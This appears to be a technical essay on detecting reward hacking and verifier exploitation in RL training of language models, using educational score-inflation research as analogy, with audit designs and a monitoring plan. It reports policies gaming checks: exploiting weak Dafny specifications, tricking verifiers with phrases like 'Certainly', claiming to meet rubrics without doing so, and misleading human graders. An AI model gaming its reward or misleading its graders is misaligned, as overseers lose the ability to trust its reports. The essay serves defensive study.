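More checking can make a verifier worse at catching the flaws it already tends to miss. Suppose a majority vote of nine independent checks decides each label. The vote catches a flaw 90% of the time if a single check catches it 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time if a single check catches it 30% of the time. Retraining the verifier on these labels would make it better at catching the first kind of flaw and worse at catching the second, and the policy could then learn to exploit the second. The policy's scores would rise and the verifier would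 agree with its labels more often, even though both had become less mathematically sound.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition mathematics, which would be surprising if the model had drifted far. The closest thing to a test of the risk is the GRPO run with a judge's labels, in which one learned model corrected another. At the end of that run, the score overstated the true reward by 0.24, compared with 0.13 when the labels came from execution.

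Another approach sets the model and its verifier against each other. Reddy M and Karmakar cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, in which models trained to convince a weaker verifier wrote reasoning that people found easier to check.

### Revising the rubric

A developer who sees a policy exploiting a rubric can change the rubric partway through training, but changing only the weights may not be enough. In Mahmoud's medical run with the strong verifier, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose by 14.9 points, while its result on the criteria about avoiding errors fell by only 2.0. The final policy would have scored below the base model only if the avoidance criteria had carried more than about 88% of the weight. Yet judges without rubrics clearly preferred the base model. The existing criteria evidently missed most of the harm, so a useful revision would have to add criteria,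 such as a penalty for each false claim.

New criteria help only if the judge applies them. The models in TASTE gave weight to the research question despite the rubric's instructions. New instructions also failed to stop the reference judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* from rewarding refusals based on an invented rule. Removing distracting information from the judge's input, as Baig and colleagues did with the question, may work better than telling the judge to ignore it.

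### Exact checkers and faulty specifications

Proof checkers and similar tools do not rely on a judge's discretion. Dafny, for example, is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. If the proof succeeds, the program meets the specification, but the specification may not capture what its writer wanted.

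Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny tasks. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, but 0 if the model had changed the specification or switched off the verifier. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

Tan then read the policy's programs for five of those tasks. One was a packing problem whose specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the policy returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that computed the area, so the policy called that function. Both programs met their specifications. Tan concludes that the reward curve measures success at the verification pipeline, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks". Five tasks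 are too few to show how much of the rise came from such loopholes.

To remove weak specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well the specification matched the task and how much of the solution it revealed. About half passed. Only 29% of tasks from the source used in the first run passed, though some of the others failed only because they were too easy. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Later training that let the policy revise its program using the verifier's error messages raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The policy could therefore still improve on stricter tasks, but much less than the first run's curve had suggested.

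The filter brings back a learned judge, which grades specifications instead of programs. Because the judge finishes before training starts, the policy can't influence its grades, but the policy can exploit any weak specification that the judge let through. Having experts write the specifications is slow. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize an advanced result in mathematics, in which a team of experts spent a month translating the statement of one key theorem.

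### Comparing scores before and after a refresh

Replacing or retraining a verifier changes what its scores mean, much as a new exam does. In the 1991 study of a school district, mathematics scores fell when the district changed its test, then recovered within a few years. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, calls this pattern the sawtooth effect.

Ofqual's *An investigation into the ‘Sawtooth Effect’ in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) looked for the pattern after reforms in 2010 and 2011. The first of its two studies tracked grade boundaries, the marks that pupils need for each grade, in more than 1,500 exam and coursework units. Rising boundaries suggest that pupils are earning higher marks. The boundaries rose fairly quickly for three years and more slowly after that. Ofqual estimated that this was equivalent to results improving by about 2% a year at first and 0.5% a year later.

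Boundaries can also rise because the questions get easier or the marking more lenient. To check for this, examiners in the second study ranked pupils' scripts in four subjects, written before the reform, soon after it, and once schools seemed to have got used to the new exam. Most of the rankings broadly matched the boundaries. Ofqual concluded that schools need roughly three years to get used to a new exam, and that later gains are better evidence of real improvement in the subject.

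Unfamiliarity with the format explains only part of the drop. According to *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, a later Ofqual report, the first pupils after a reform also learn less because their teachers are still getting used to the new content. Ofqual adjusts grades so that these pupils aren't disadvantaged. A developer should not make the same adjustment after refreshing a verifier. If scores drop because the new verifier no longer gives false credit, raising them to the old average would restore the inflation.

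Unlike an exam board, a developer can have both verifiers grade the same saved outputs. Here is an invented example:

| Outputs | Old verifier | New verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| At the refresh | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 500 steps after the refresh | Not used | 0.62 |

The drop from 0.70 to 0.62 between the two training curves comes from the change of verifier and doesn't show that the policy got worse. On the new verifier, the policy's score rose by 0.15 up to the refresh, half the gain measured by the old one, and has risen by another 0.12 since. The policy may be solving more problems since the refresh, or it may be learning the new verifier's preferences and mistakes.

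In one experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar periodically retrained the verifier while a search looked for high-scoring programs. They mistakenly compared each new candidate's score with the score the current best program had received before the retraining. After the first retraining, no candidate could beat the old score, and the search stayed at a true reward of 0.207. When they rescored the current best program after each retraining, the search reached 0.282.

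Policies can also adapt to a new verifier much faster than schools adapt to a new exam. Egashira's policies took only about 50 steps to raise one verifier's false-positive rate to nearly 100%. If a developer refreshes such a verifier every 500 steps, the policy could exploit it for nine-tenths of training.

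## Audit measures: checking a verifier with a grader that is not the reward

A refreshed verifier independently measures a policy only until the developer starts training the policy against it. To find out how much of a gain is real, the developer needs an audit measure that is not part of the reward. In education, the usual audit measure is NAEP, but its drawbacks led researchers to a different design.

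### The trouble with a separate test

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, list the drawbacks of auditing one test with another. A suitable second test often doesn't exist. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades, and not every year. The two tests usually have different scales and may cover different content. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, and schools may excuse different pupils from each test.

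Whether a difference in content matters depends on what people want the scores to show. After Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, NAEP's governing board convened a panel on how to use NAEP to check state results. The panel concluded that "any amount of growth" on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, partly because the two tests differ in format and difficulty. By that standard, NAEP confirmed Kentucky's mathematics gains, even though they were about four times as large on the state test. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the test with what it is meant to measure. Hardly anyone wants to know how well pupils handle one particular format, so a gain that disappears in another format is a threat to validity. Their first step in building an audit is therefore to define what the scores should measure. Similarly, a developer can judge whether a gain from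 clear layout is inflation only after deciding whether clear layout is part of good reasoning.

A policy can answer audit prompts at every checkpoint under the same conditions as in training, so timing and effort are smaller problems, but differences in content and scale remain.

### Audit items inside the operational test

Koretz and Béguin's alternative is the self-monitoring assessment, a high-stakes test that contains some audit items. The audit items measure what the test is meant to measure, without the predictable features that preparation targets. Content audit items cover material that the ordinary questions leave out, while style audit items cover the same material as the ordinary questions in an unfamiliar form. For example, if every graph on a test has a positive slope and intercept, a style audit item might use a negative slope.

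The idea follows from Koretz's test weights. If the score ζ is a function of a pupil's performance π on many elements, element i has a weight equal to the score's sensitivity to it:

λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

Knowing the common whole-number side lengths of right-angled triangles helps students score on most questions about Pythagoras's theorem. It doesn't help on a question that allows a calculator and has a decimal answer, but knowing the theorem still earns the mark.

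Suppose O is the average on the ordinary items and A the average on the audit items, in years 1 and 2. The estimate of inflation is the change in the gap between them:

inflation = (O₂ − A₂) − (O₁ − A₁)

The first gap has to be subtracted from the later one because the audit items may simply be harder. The main difficulty for a testing programme that adds audit items late is that it has no first gap to subtract. If pupils answer 70% of the ordinary items and 50% of the audit items correctly in the third year, the 20-point gap could come from harder items, inflation or both. Linking the years through repeated questions doesn't help, because if coaching has made those questions easier, the gain is counted as learning and built into the scale.

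Koretz and Béguin describe several designs, which differ mostly in when the audit items enter the test.

| Audit items enter | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year | The gap is known before anyone prepares | Nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit |
| In the first year, as several sets used in turn | As above, with less chance to prepare for any one set | Needs many more items |
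| After a few years | The items can target actual preparation | No starting gap |
| After a few years, and also in a place where the test has no stakes | Pupils who weren't coached supply the starting gap | Costly, and those pupils may not try or may have a different curriculum |

The last design is hard to arrange in schools because another district's teachers gain nothing by giving up the time. It is easy in model training because the saved starting policy has never trained against the verifier. A developer who discovers an exploit halfway through a run can therefore write new audit prompts and still measure the starting gap, unless the prompts are so hard that the starting policy gets almost none of them right.

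### Three trials in New York

In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) tried the method on New York's fourth-, seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics tests. They chose a state where score inflation was already established. In the first three years of the state's testing programme, average eighth-grade scores rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over a four-year period that included those years.

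The first trial put six audit items into each form of a separate field test, which had small samples and gave pupils little reason to try. The second used the real test and had large samples, but the state allowed at most four audit items per form. The third was unplanned. The state responded to concerns about score inflation by lengthening its tests and adding questions on standards it had never tested before. The researchers used those new questions as the audit, which gave them very large samples and more items, although the state's contractor had chosen the questions.

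None of the trials had a starting gap for comparison, so the researchers tested whether the gap was wider among pupils whose teachers had the most reason to coach them. Because schools were under pressure to raise the number of pupils rated proficient, the researchers mainly compared "bubble" students, who had scored up to three points below the proficiency mark the year before, with everyone else.

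The fourth-grade results fit the hypothesis well. In all seven samples that passed a minimum reliability check, the gap was significantly larger for bubble students, with p below 0.001 in six of them. Poverty had a weaker and less consistent relation to the gap. In the third trial, its effect was about a third that of bubble status.

The other grades were less informative. Most of the seventh-grade audit forms were barely harder than the ordinary questions, which suggests that the items weren't working as audits. The researchers had kept the differences in style small so that nothing else would vary, so the audit items may not have been novel enough. In one grade of the third trial, the state seems to have made the ordinary questions less predictable too, which would have left little for the audit to detect.

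Short audits also produce very noisy gaps. Suppose the ordinary items have a reliability of 0.9, the audit items have one of 0.5, and the two scores correlate at 0.65 and vary equally. The reliability of the difference between them is then

(0.9 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.65) / (2 − 2 × 0.65) = 0.14

so 86% of the variation in pupils' gaps is error. Most of the New York forms did worse than this. A developer who only compares averages over thousands of prompts can tolerate that much noise, but one who wants to know which individual prompts a policy is exploiting can't.

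Attributing the fourth-grade pattern to coaching also assumes that the gap would otherwise be the same for bubble students as for others, which isn't certain. If audit items are harder, students in the middle of the range lose more marks on them than the best students do. For example, the same increase in difficulty might take one student from 73% correct to 50%, and another from 95% to about 88%. The trials are good evidence that audit items can detect a pattern that coaching would cause, but they don't measure how much of New York's gain was inflated.

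Briggs (2010) objects to the whole audit approach in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. Developers can run experiments more easily than school systems can. Zhang, for example, trained one set of policies on a weak test suite and another on a stronger one. But to compare the two sets, Zhang still needed a measure that favoured neither suite's mistakes, so this kind of experiment depends on a good audit.

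### One system for incentives, another for measurement

Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that no single testing system can both measure pupils' progress and give teachers good incentives. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, test makers have to reuse questions or try them out in advance. In many systems, a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's test. Test makers also want the reused questions to be a miniature version of the whole test, which makes them ideal for coaching. A test made entirely of new questions in unpredictable formats would discourage coaching, but then nobody could tell whether scores rose because pupils had learned more or because the test was easier.

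Neal would therefore use two systems. A conventional test with low stakes would track achievement. A second test, with new questions and varied formats, would determine teachers' rewards. The second test doesn't need the same scale every year, because rewards can depend on rank. Neal and Gadi Barlevy propose grouping pupils who start at a similar level, ranking them within each group at the end of the year, and judging teachers by their pupils' ranks.

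Neal's main new evidence comes from the exam for American accountants. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the content and format stayed roughly the same. The accountants' institute says that its scoring holds the standard constant and that a higher pass rate "simply means that candidates are better prepared." In 2011 the institute changed the section's computer format but did not significantly change the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered in 2012. Neal's explanation is that preparation companies had taught candidates to handle the old format and then had to learn the new one.

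That is the most likely interpretation, but the fall doesn't show how much of the earlier rise was spurious. Some candidates may have known the material and lost marks because the format was unfamiliar. However, the institute changed both format and content on three other sections, and their pass rates fell by only about 5% or less, which would be odd if unfamiliarity were the main cause.

Neal's argument applies quite directly to GRPO. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so its reward, like the scores in Neal's teacher contests, doesn't need a stable scale. A developer can change the rubric's wording, the judge or the answer format during training, as long as all the responses in a group get the same version. The developer can then track progress with a separate grader and set of prompts, both frozen and never used as a reward. Koretz and Béguin think that making a whole school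 test unpredictable would take too many new questions. Varying a judge's instructions takes much less work, though it won't remove an error that every version shares.

### Building an audit for a verifier

An audit can change the prompts, the grader or both. Changing only the prompts is the most common check and the easiest to misread. The word "Certainly" made Egashira's flawed verifier accept wrong answers to any sum, so testing the policy on new sums with the same verifier would have shown the same false gain.

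| Audit | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved prompts, scored by the training verifier | Gains limited to the training prompts | Exploits that work on any prompt |
| A panel of other models | Credit that only the training verifier gives | Errors that all the models share |
| Human experts | Unsound reasoning and gaps in the rubric | Subtle errors in persuasive answers |
| Execution or proof checks on a sample | Programs and proofs that don't work | Weak tests and faulty specifications |
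| Matched prompts | Reliance on a format, a wording or particular names | Exploits that survive the change |

Reserved prompts resemble content audit items if they cover topics or skills that the training set leaves out. They are most useful with a grader that has different information from the training verifier. For example, if the reward depends only on final answers, experts can read a random sample of the derivations. If the reward depends on a rubric, some experts should grade without the rubric, as Mahmoud's judges did in one comparison.

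Matched prompts are the equivalent of style audit items. The developer writes two versions of a problem that require the same reasoning but differ in something incidental, such as the units, the order of the facts or where the answer has to go. Helff did this after the policy had answered, by renaming the trains and cars. If training raises the pass rate much more on the familiar version than on the other, part of the gain depends on the incidental feature. The starting policy should also answer both versions, in case one is harder.

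The New York trials also suggest that a developer should test the audit before relying on it. A gap that stays at zero may mean that the verifier is valid or that the audit items are too similar to the training items. To distinguish the two, the developer can train a small policy against a verifier with a planted error, as Egashira and colleagues did, and check whether the audit detects the error.

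### How much of a gain generalizes

Suppose a policy's training score rises from 50% to 70%, while its score on an audit with new prompts and a reference grader rises from 42% to 50%. The training score gained 20 points and the audit score gained 8, so 40% of the training gain generalizes. The gap between the two scores grew from 8 points to 20, so the inflation is 12 points. A developer who ran the audit only at the end would see a 20-point gap and might conclude that the entire gain was false.

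Scoring each set of prompts with both graders shows where the 12 points went:

| Gain in points | Training verifier | Reference grader |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 20 | 11 |
| Reserved prompts | 16 | 8 |

Changing the grader on the training prompts removes 9 points, and changing the prompts as well removes another 3. If the prompts are changed first, they account for 4 points and the grader for 8. In either order, the verifier is the larger problem, and more varied training prompts wouldn't solve it.

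The 40% is reliable only if the two scores would have risen equally without inflation, and differences in difficulty can make them rise unequally. For example, a rise from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds of success by 2.33. If the audit prompts were so hard that the policy started at 10%, the same improvement in odds would raise its audit score to only 20.6%. The calculation would then divide a 10.6-point gain by a 20-point gain and give 53% as the share that generalized, even though the whole gain was real.

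A ceiling on the training score has the opposite effect. If the training score rises from 90% to 98% while the audit score rises from 50% to 70%, the audit score appears to have gained two and a half times as much, but in log-odds it has gained half as much. *Sensitivity of school ratings to scaling* notes that ceilings are common in high-stakes testing, often because inflation has pushed scores up. It also describes earlier work in which different estimates of schools' performance correlated at 0.79 to 0.99 but often put the same school in different performance bands.

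Using log-odds reduces this distortion but requires assuming that one kind of ability accounts for success on both sets of prompts. It is safer to choose audit prompts on which the starting policy scores about as well as on the training prompts. In the main example, where the starting scores were 50% and 42%, log-odds give 38%, almost the same as the simple calculation.

The reference grader's errors shrink the audit gain even if training doesn't change its error rates. If it rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a true rise of 10 points appears as 8, because 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8. The share that generalizes would then be 50%. Scores on different scales, such as a pass rate and an average mark from 1 to 5, can't be used in the calculation until the developer converts them, for example by having both graders make pass-or-fail decisions.

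Sampling error may matter more than any of this. If each checkpoint answers 500 audit prompts once, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gain runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the share that generalizes could be from 9% to 71%. Ten times as many prompts would narrow that range to 30–50%. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints usually helps too. Experts who grade only 200 responses from each checkpoint can't reliably tell an 8-point gain from none.

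### When the reference grader is wrong too

Suppose a model's score on the verifier rises by 20 points, of which 8 are real improvement and 12 come from exploits. If the reference grader accepts half of those exploits, the audit score rises by 14 points, and 70% of the gain seems to generalize when only 40% does. An audit that shares errors with the verifier therefore tends to overstate validity. Koretz and Sheila Barron had this problem when they compared new test questions with reused ones in Kentucky. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were modestly harder relative to the reused ones in schools with larger gains, but they found no such relation in reading. Koretz and Béguin think the comparison probably missed some score inflation, because the new questions resembled the old ones and coaching may have helped with both.

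Models from different developers may share fewer errors, but it is better to test them on the policy's own outputs. On problems with known solutions, a developer can collect the wrong answers that the training verifier accepted and measure how many the reference grader also accepts. Neither agreement on ordinary answers nor a panel's unanimous verdicts, such as those behind Mahmoud's exploitation rate, can show this rate.

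Human graders can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems. Those models are now old, but later studies that use experts as the final standard may have the same problem. Mahmoud's medical experts, for instance, never graded the policies trained against the verifiers. Experts may need more time, source documents or the results of running the code, and the sample should include trained outputs that are known to be wrong.

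### Keeping pressure off the audit

An audit score stops being independent once it affects which policy the developer keeps. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each answers 500 audit prompts, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the top-scoring checkpoint will score about 4 points too high on average, which is half the audit gain in the worked example. Choosing checkpoints by audit score is a form of best-of-N, so it puts less optimization pressure on the audit than training against it would, but the pressure grows as the developer tries more settings and repeats more runs.

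The simplest remedy is to split the audit prompts in half, choose the checkpoint with one half and report its score on the other. This removes the bias from choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but not the bias from grader errors, since a checkpoint that benefits from the reference grader's errors on one half will probably benefit from them on the other. The final report therefore also needs a different grader, ideally one that played no part in earlier runs. Koretz and Béguin's rotating design can keep the prompts useful for longer. The developer scores the starting policy on several audit sets, then uses them one at a time.

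Hardly anyone in a testing system has a reason to want an audit. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone benefits from larger score gains, and an audit can only leave those gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They conclude that self-monitoring assessments need either a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in the scores. A team that has promised an improvement has the same conflict of interest, so someone else should hold the reserved prompts and decide when to use them.

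## Warning signs during training and a worked monitoring plan

Developers often train against cheap verifiers because better graders cost too much to score every output. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, grading responses to 1,000 HealthBench questions costs about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.77 with the open model Gemma 4 31B. Developers can afford occasional audits with the expensive grader, but a policy can change a lot between audits. *Rubric Dropout* describes a medical run in which the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A single audit at step 600 would have missed the best checkpoint. Cheaper signals can show when to run an audit early.

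### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues derived one such signal from the policy's own probabilities. As a policy learns to satisfy rubrics, the responses it writes without seeing a rubric should become more like those it writes with the rubric in front of it. The self-internalization gap measures the remaining difference. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric for each of 300 prompts into the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses. They then computed how probable the same policy found each response with the rubric and without it:

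gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If a response averages −0.60 per token with the rubric and −0.85 without it, its gap is −0.25. The average gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the two ways of responding converge.

With the sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the same policy without it. KL divergence is the average log of a probability ratio, and that log equals a difference in log-probabilities, so averaging the differences over responses written with the rubric gives the divergence per token. Unlike the divergence from the starting policy, this divergence should shrink when the policy learns what the rubric requires.

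In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Both rose for much of training, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence than the correlation. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training verifier's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical verifier, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak.

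The signal may fail elsewhere because it depends on the policy responding well when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud's untrained policy scored 0.75 on medical prompts when shown the rubric, more than training ever achieved without it. On a hard mathematics problem, a list of criteria may not help the policy find a solution, and the gap would then measure how far the policy is from a bad answer.

The gap also can't show what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end, yet judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model. A collapsed policy that writes "Solution" regardless of its instructions might even get a perfect reading, because the rubric makes no difference to its output and the gap is zero.

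### Changes in the outputs

Response length is easy to track but hard to interpret. In Mahmoud's medical runs, responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls length "the vehicle, not the cause" of a similar decline, because a variant with responses 42% shorter was rated no more appropriate. Length can also fall. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, one model's responses grew sharply while its reward dropped, then shrank to nine tokens as the reward recovered.

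Counting the items in a model's output can reveal padding that a length measurement misses. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name emotions with a reward that ignored synonyms, so each extra word was another chance of a match, and the model's lists of emotions grew. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards for covering the points in human critiques and learned to write too many critiques. Under a revised reward, it repeated the same critique. Developers should therefore count both total and distinct items.

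Another warning sign is a claim in the response that it satisfies the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly produced such claims even when the required derivation was missing. Stricter regrading cut its average score from 0.83 to 0.42. By step 600, the judge was giving full marks to all eight responses in 41.2% of groups. The training log already contains that share, but the share would also rise if the policy had mastered its prompts.

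Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's next-token choices are, tends to fall when responses settle into a template. In *Autorubric* (2026), entropy was the only one of four indicators to fall along with quality. The validation score dropped from 0.795 at step 25 to 0.629 at step 45, while KL divergence stayed bounded, format compliance was stable and length showed no steady trend.

All these signs may be absent if the exploit resembles ordinary work, such as a response that discusses the right topic without making the required claim. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a flattering tone can raise the reward while barely changing KL divergence. It adds that diagnostics such as audit scores come under optimization pressure once they are used to guide training.

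A sudden acceleration in scores deserves attention even when two graders agree. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the policies that learned to fool both judges improved slowly for 700–1,000 steps, then much faster. Internal activations may give earlier warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the output, but tested this on only one benchmark.

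### An agent that reads the training log

Tracking a fixed list of features works only if the list includes the one being exploited. Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, used a language-model agent to search for that feature instead. The agent receives the training steps, prompts, responses, scores and rubrics, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the policy is exploiting, measures how often that feature appears, and narrows down the step at which it took hold. If the agent can't confirm any of its guesses, it raises no alarm.

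The table compares its estimates with the known onsets. The ranges show how the onset varies with the thresholds that define it.

| Data set and planted bias | Known onset | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
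| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

The errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where exploitation grew gradually. Only two estimates fell outside the range, by five and six steps. Reading a log cost about $0.05. A simpler monitor that judged three responses at each of 16 steps separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

The agent read logs of complete runs, in which the late responses made the exploit obvious. Monitoring a live run would be harder, because at step 100 the agent would not yet have those late responses. Wang and colleagues also scored it only on runs with hacking and a single planted bias, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. For now, it is better suited to explaining a suspicious audit than to deciding when to stop training.

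### How many outputs to audit

Suppose 5% of the starting policy's outputs are false positives, and the developer wants to notice if the share reaches 10%. The number of outputs to audit at each of the two checkpoints is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The answer is about 435.

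For a correlation r between verifier and reference scores, the calculation first converts r to z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose standard error is close to 1/√(n − 3) whatever the value of r. Then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (z₁ − z₂)² + 3

A fall in correlation from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers Fisher's z from 1.099 to 0.867, so detecting it requires about 300 outputs per checkpoint. Range restriction alone can cause such a fall, and a larger sample won't rule that out.

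Both formulas assume independent outputs, separate samples at the two checkpoints and a reference grader that makes no errors. The second also assumes roughly normal scores. The number of outputs changes considerably in other situations:

| Situation | Outputs per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| False positives rise from 5% to 10% of outputs | 435 |
| They rise from 30% to 35% | 1,380 |
| The rate refers only to wrong outputs, which are a fifth of the total | 2,175 |
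| Ten checkpoints, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | 740 |
| Eight responses per prompt, whose errors correlate at 0.3 | 1,350 |
| 2,000 outputs from the starting policy | 215 |

The easiest saving is in the last row, because the developer audits the starting policy only once. Taking one response per prompt also avoids the penalty for correlated errors.

Detecting large failures takes far fewer outputs. In one run in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge's pass rate on 256 held-out arithmetic problems rose from 65% to 81% while the share of correct answers stayed near 24%. About 120 problems would have been enough to detect a rise that large.

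### Which outputs to audit

A random sample contains few high-scoring outputs, which are the ones that training reinforces and where the verifier's overestimates are concentrated. Suppose 15% of the highest-scoring fifth of outputs are seriously overrated, compared with 2% of the rest. The true overall share is then 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6%. The table shows three ways to divide an audit of 400 outputs, with standard errors in percentage points.

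| Top fifth / rest | Unweighted share | Error for the top fifth | Error for all outputs, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 320 | 4.6% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 160 / 240 | 7.2% | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 300 / 100 | 11.8% | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Auditing more of the top outputs makes the unweighted share too high. To correct this, the developer weights each audited output by one divided by its chance of selection. If a checkpoint has 10,000 outputs, the second design audits 160 of the top 2,000 and 240 of the other 8,000, so each audited top output counts as 12.5 outputs and each of the other audited outputs counts as 33.3. The second design gives more precise estimates than a proportional sample for both groups of interest. The third design audits so few ordinary outputs that the overall estimate gets worse.

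With a pass-or-fail verifier, only accepted outputs can be false positives, but the developer still needs to audit some rejected ones to find false negatives.

### Combining verifier and audit scores

The verifier's average is precise because it covers thousands of outputs, but it may be biased. The audit has less bias and more noise. Reardon and colleagues faced the same problem with state tests and NAEP, and compared several ways of estimating a state's true two-year change on NAEP. The typical errors, in standard deviations, come from their fitted model for the years after 2015:

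| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| State trend as reported | 0.087 |
| State trend minus the average excess | 0.072 |
| NAEP trend as reported | 0.046 |
| Prediction from the state trend | 0.025 |
| Prediction combined with the NAEP trend | 0.022 |

Subtracting the average excess helps little because the excess varies between states. The prediction instead moves each estimate towards the average NAEP change, and moves it further when state trends predict NAEP trends poorly.

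To apply this to a verifier, suppose earlier runs show that between audits the verifier's score rises by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. True quality rises by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the two gains correlate at 0.6. In the current run, the verifier's score has risen by 9 points, and an audit with a standard error of 3 shows a gain of 1. The prediction from the verifier alone is

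3 + 0.6 × (2/3) × (9 − 6) = 4.2

Its variance is 2² × (1 − 0.6²) = 2.56, compared with 9 for the audit. The audit's weight is therefore 2.56 / (2.56 + 9) = 0.22, and the combined estimate is

4.2 + 0.22 × (1 − 4.2) = 3.5

The standard error falls from 3 for the audit alone to 1.4.

The method assumes that verifier gains and true gains are related as they were in earlier runs, but hacking breaks that relation. If the audit had shown a loss of 5 points, the formula would still give a gain of about 2. The developer should therefore first check whether the audit is compatible with the prediction. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2.56 + 9) = 3.4 points. An audited gain of 1 point is 0.9 standard deviations below the prediction, so combining the two is reasonable. A loss of 5 is 2.7 standard deviations below it, so the developer should investigate instead of combining them.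 Reardon and colleagues estimated these relations from 327 pairs of trends, far more than most developers will have.

### A plan for one run

In this example, a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with rubrics for 500 steps, generating 512 responses per step. Gemma 4 31B grades the responses to provide the reward. At the HealthBench prices, grading all 256,000 responses costs about $200 with Gemma and would cost about $34,000 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the developer uses Opus only for audits.

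Developers should monitor the full run even if a pilot run showed no hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and found that hacking took over at different times in repeated runs of the same training recipe. A simulator trained on ten runs of a small model predicted the median onset of hacking in a larger model with an error of 11.3%. The simulator could help developers schedule audits, but only for exploits they can already detect.

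The plan schedules audits 50 steps apart. If 1% of the 512 responses at each step contain an exploit that the verifier accepts, the policy takes 46–157 steps to collect the 234–804 rewarded responses that preceded exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. A more common exploit could become dominant between audits, so it is important to monitor the free signals as well.

| When | What the developer does | Cost |
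|---|---|---|
| Before training | Tests the verifier on worthless responses and measures its selection error; audits 2,000 responses from the starting policy | $266 for the audit |
| Every 10 steps | Logs length, total and distinct items, entropy, and groups with all full marks | Almost nothing |
| Every 50 steps | Computes the self-internalization gap; audits 435 responses, with extra high-scoring ones | $58 per audit, and 3,000 extra responses |
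| At the end | Has GPT-5.5 grade 1,000 responses each from the starting policy and the chosen checkpoint, on new prompts; has experts compare 100 pairs blind, without rubrics | $200, plus experts' time |

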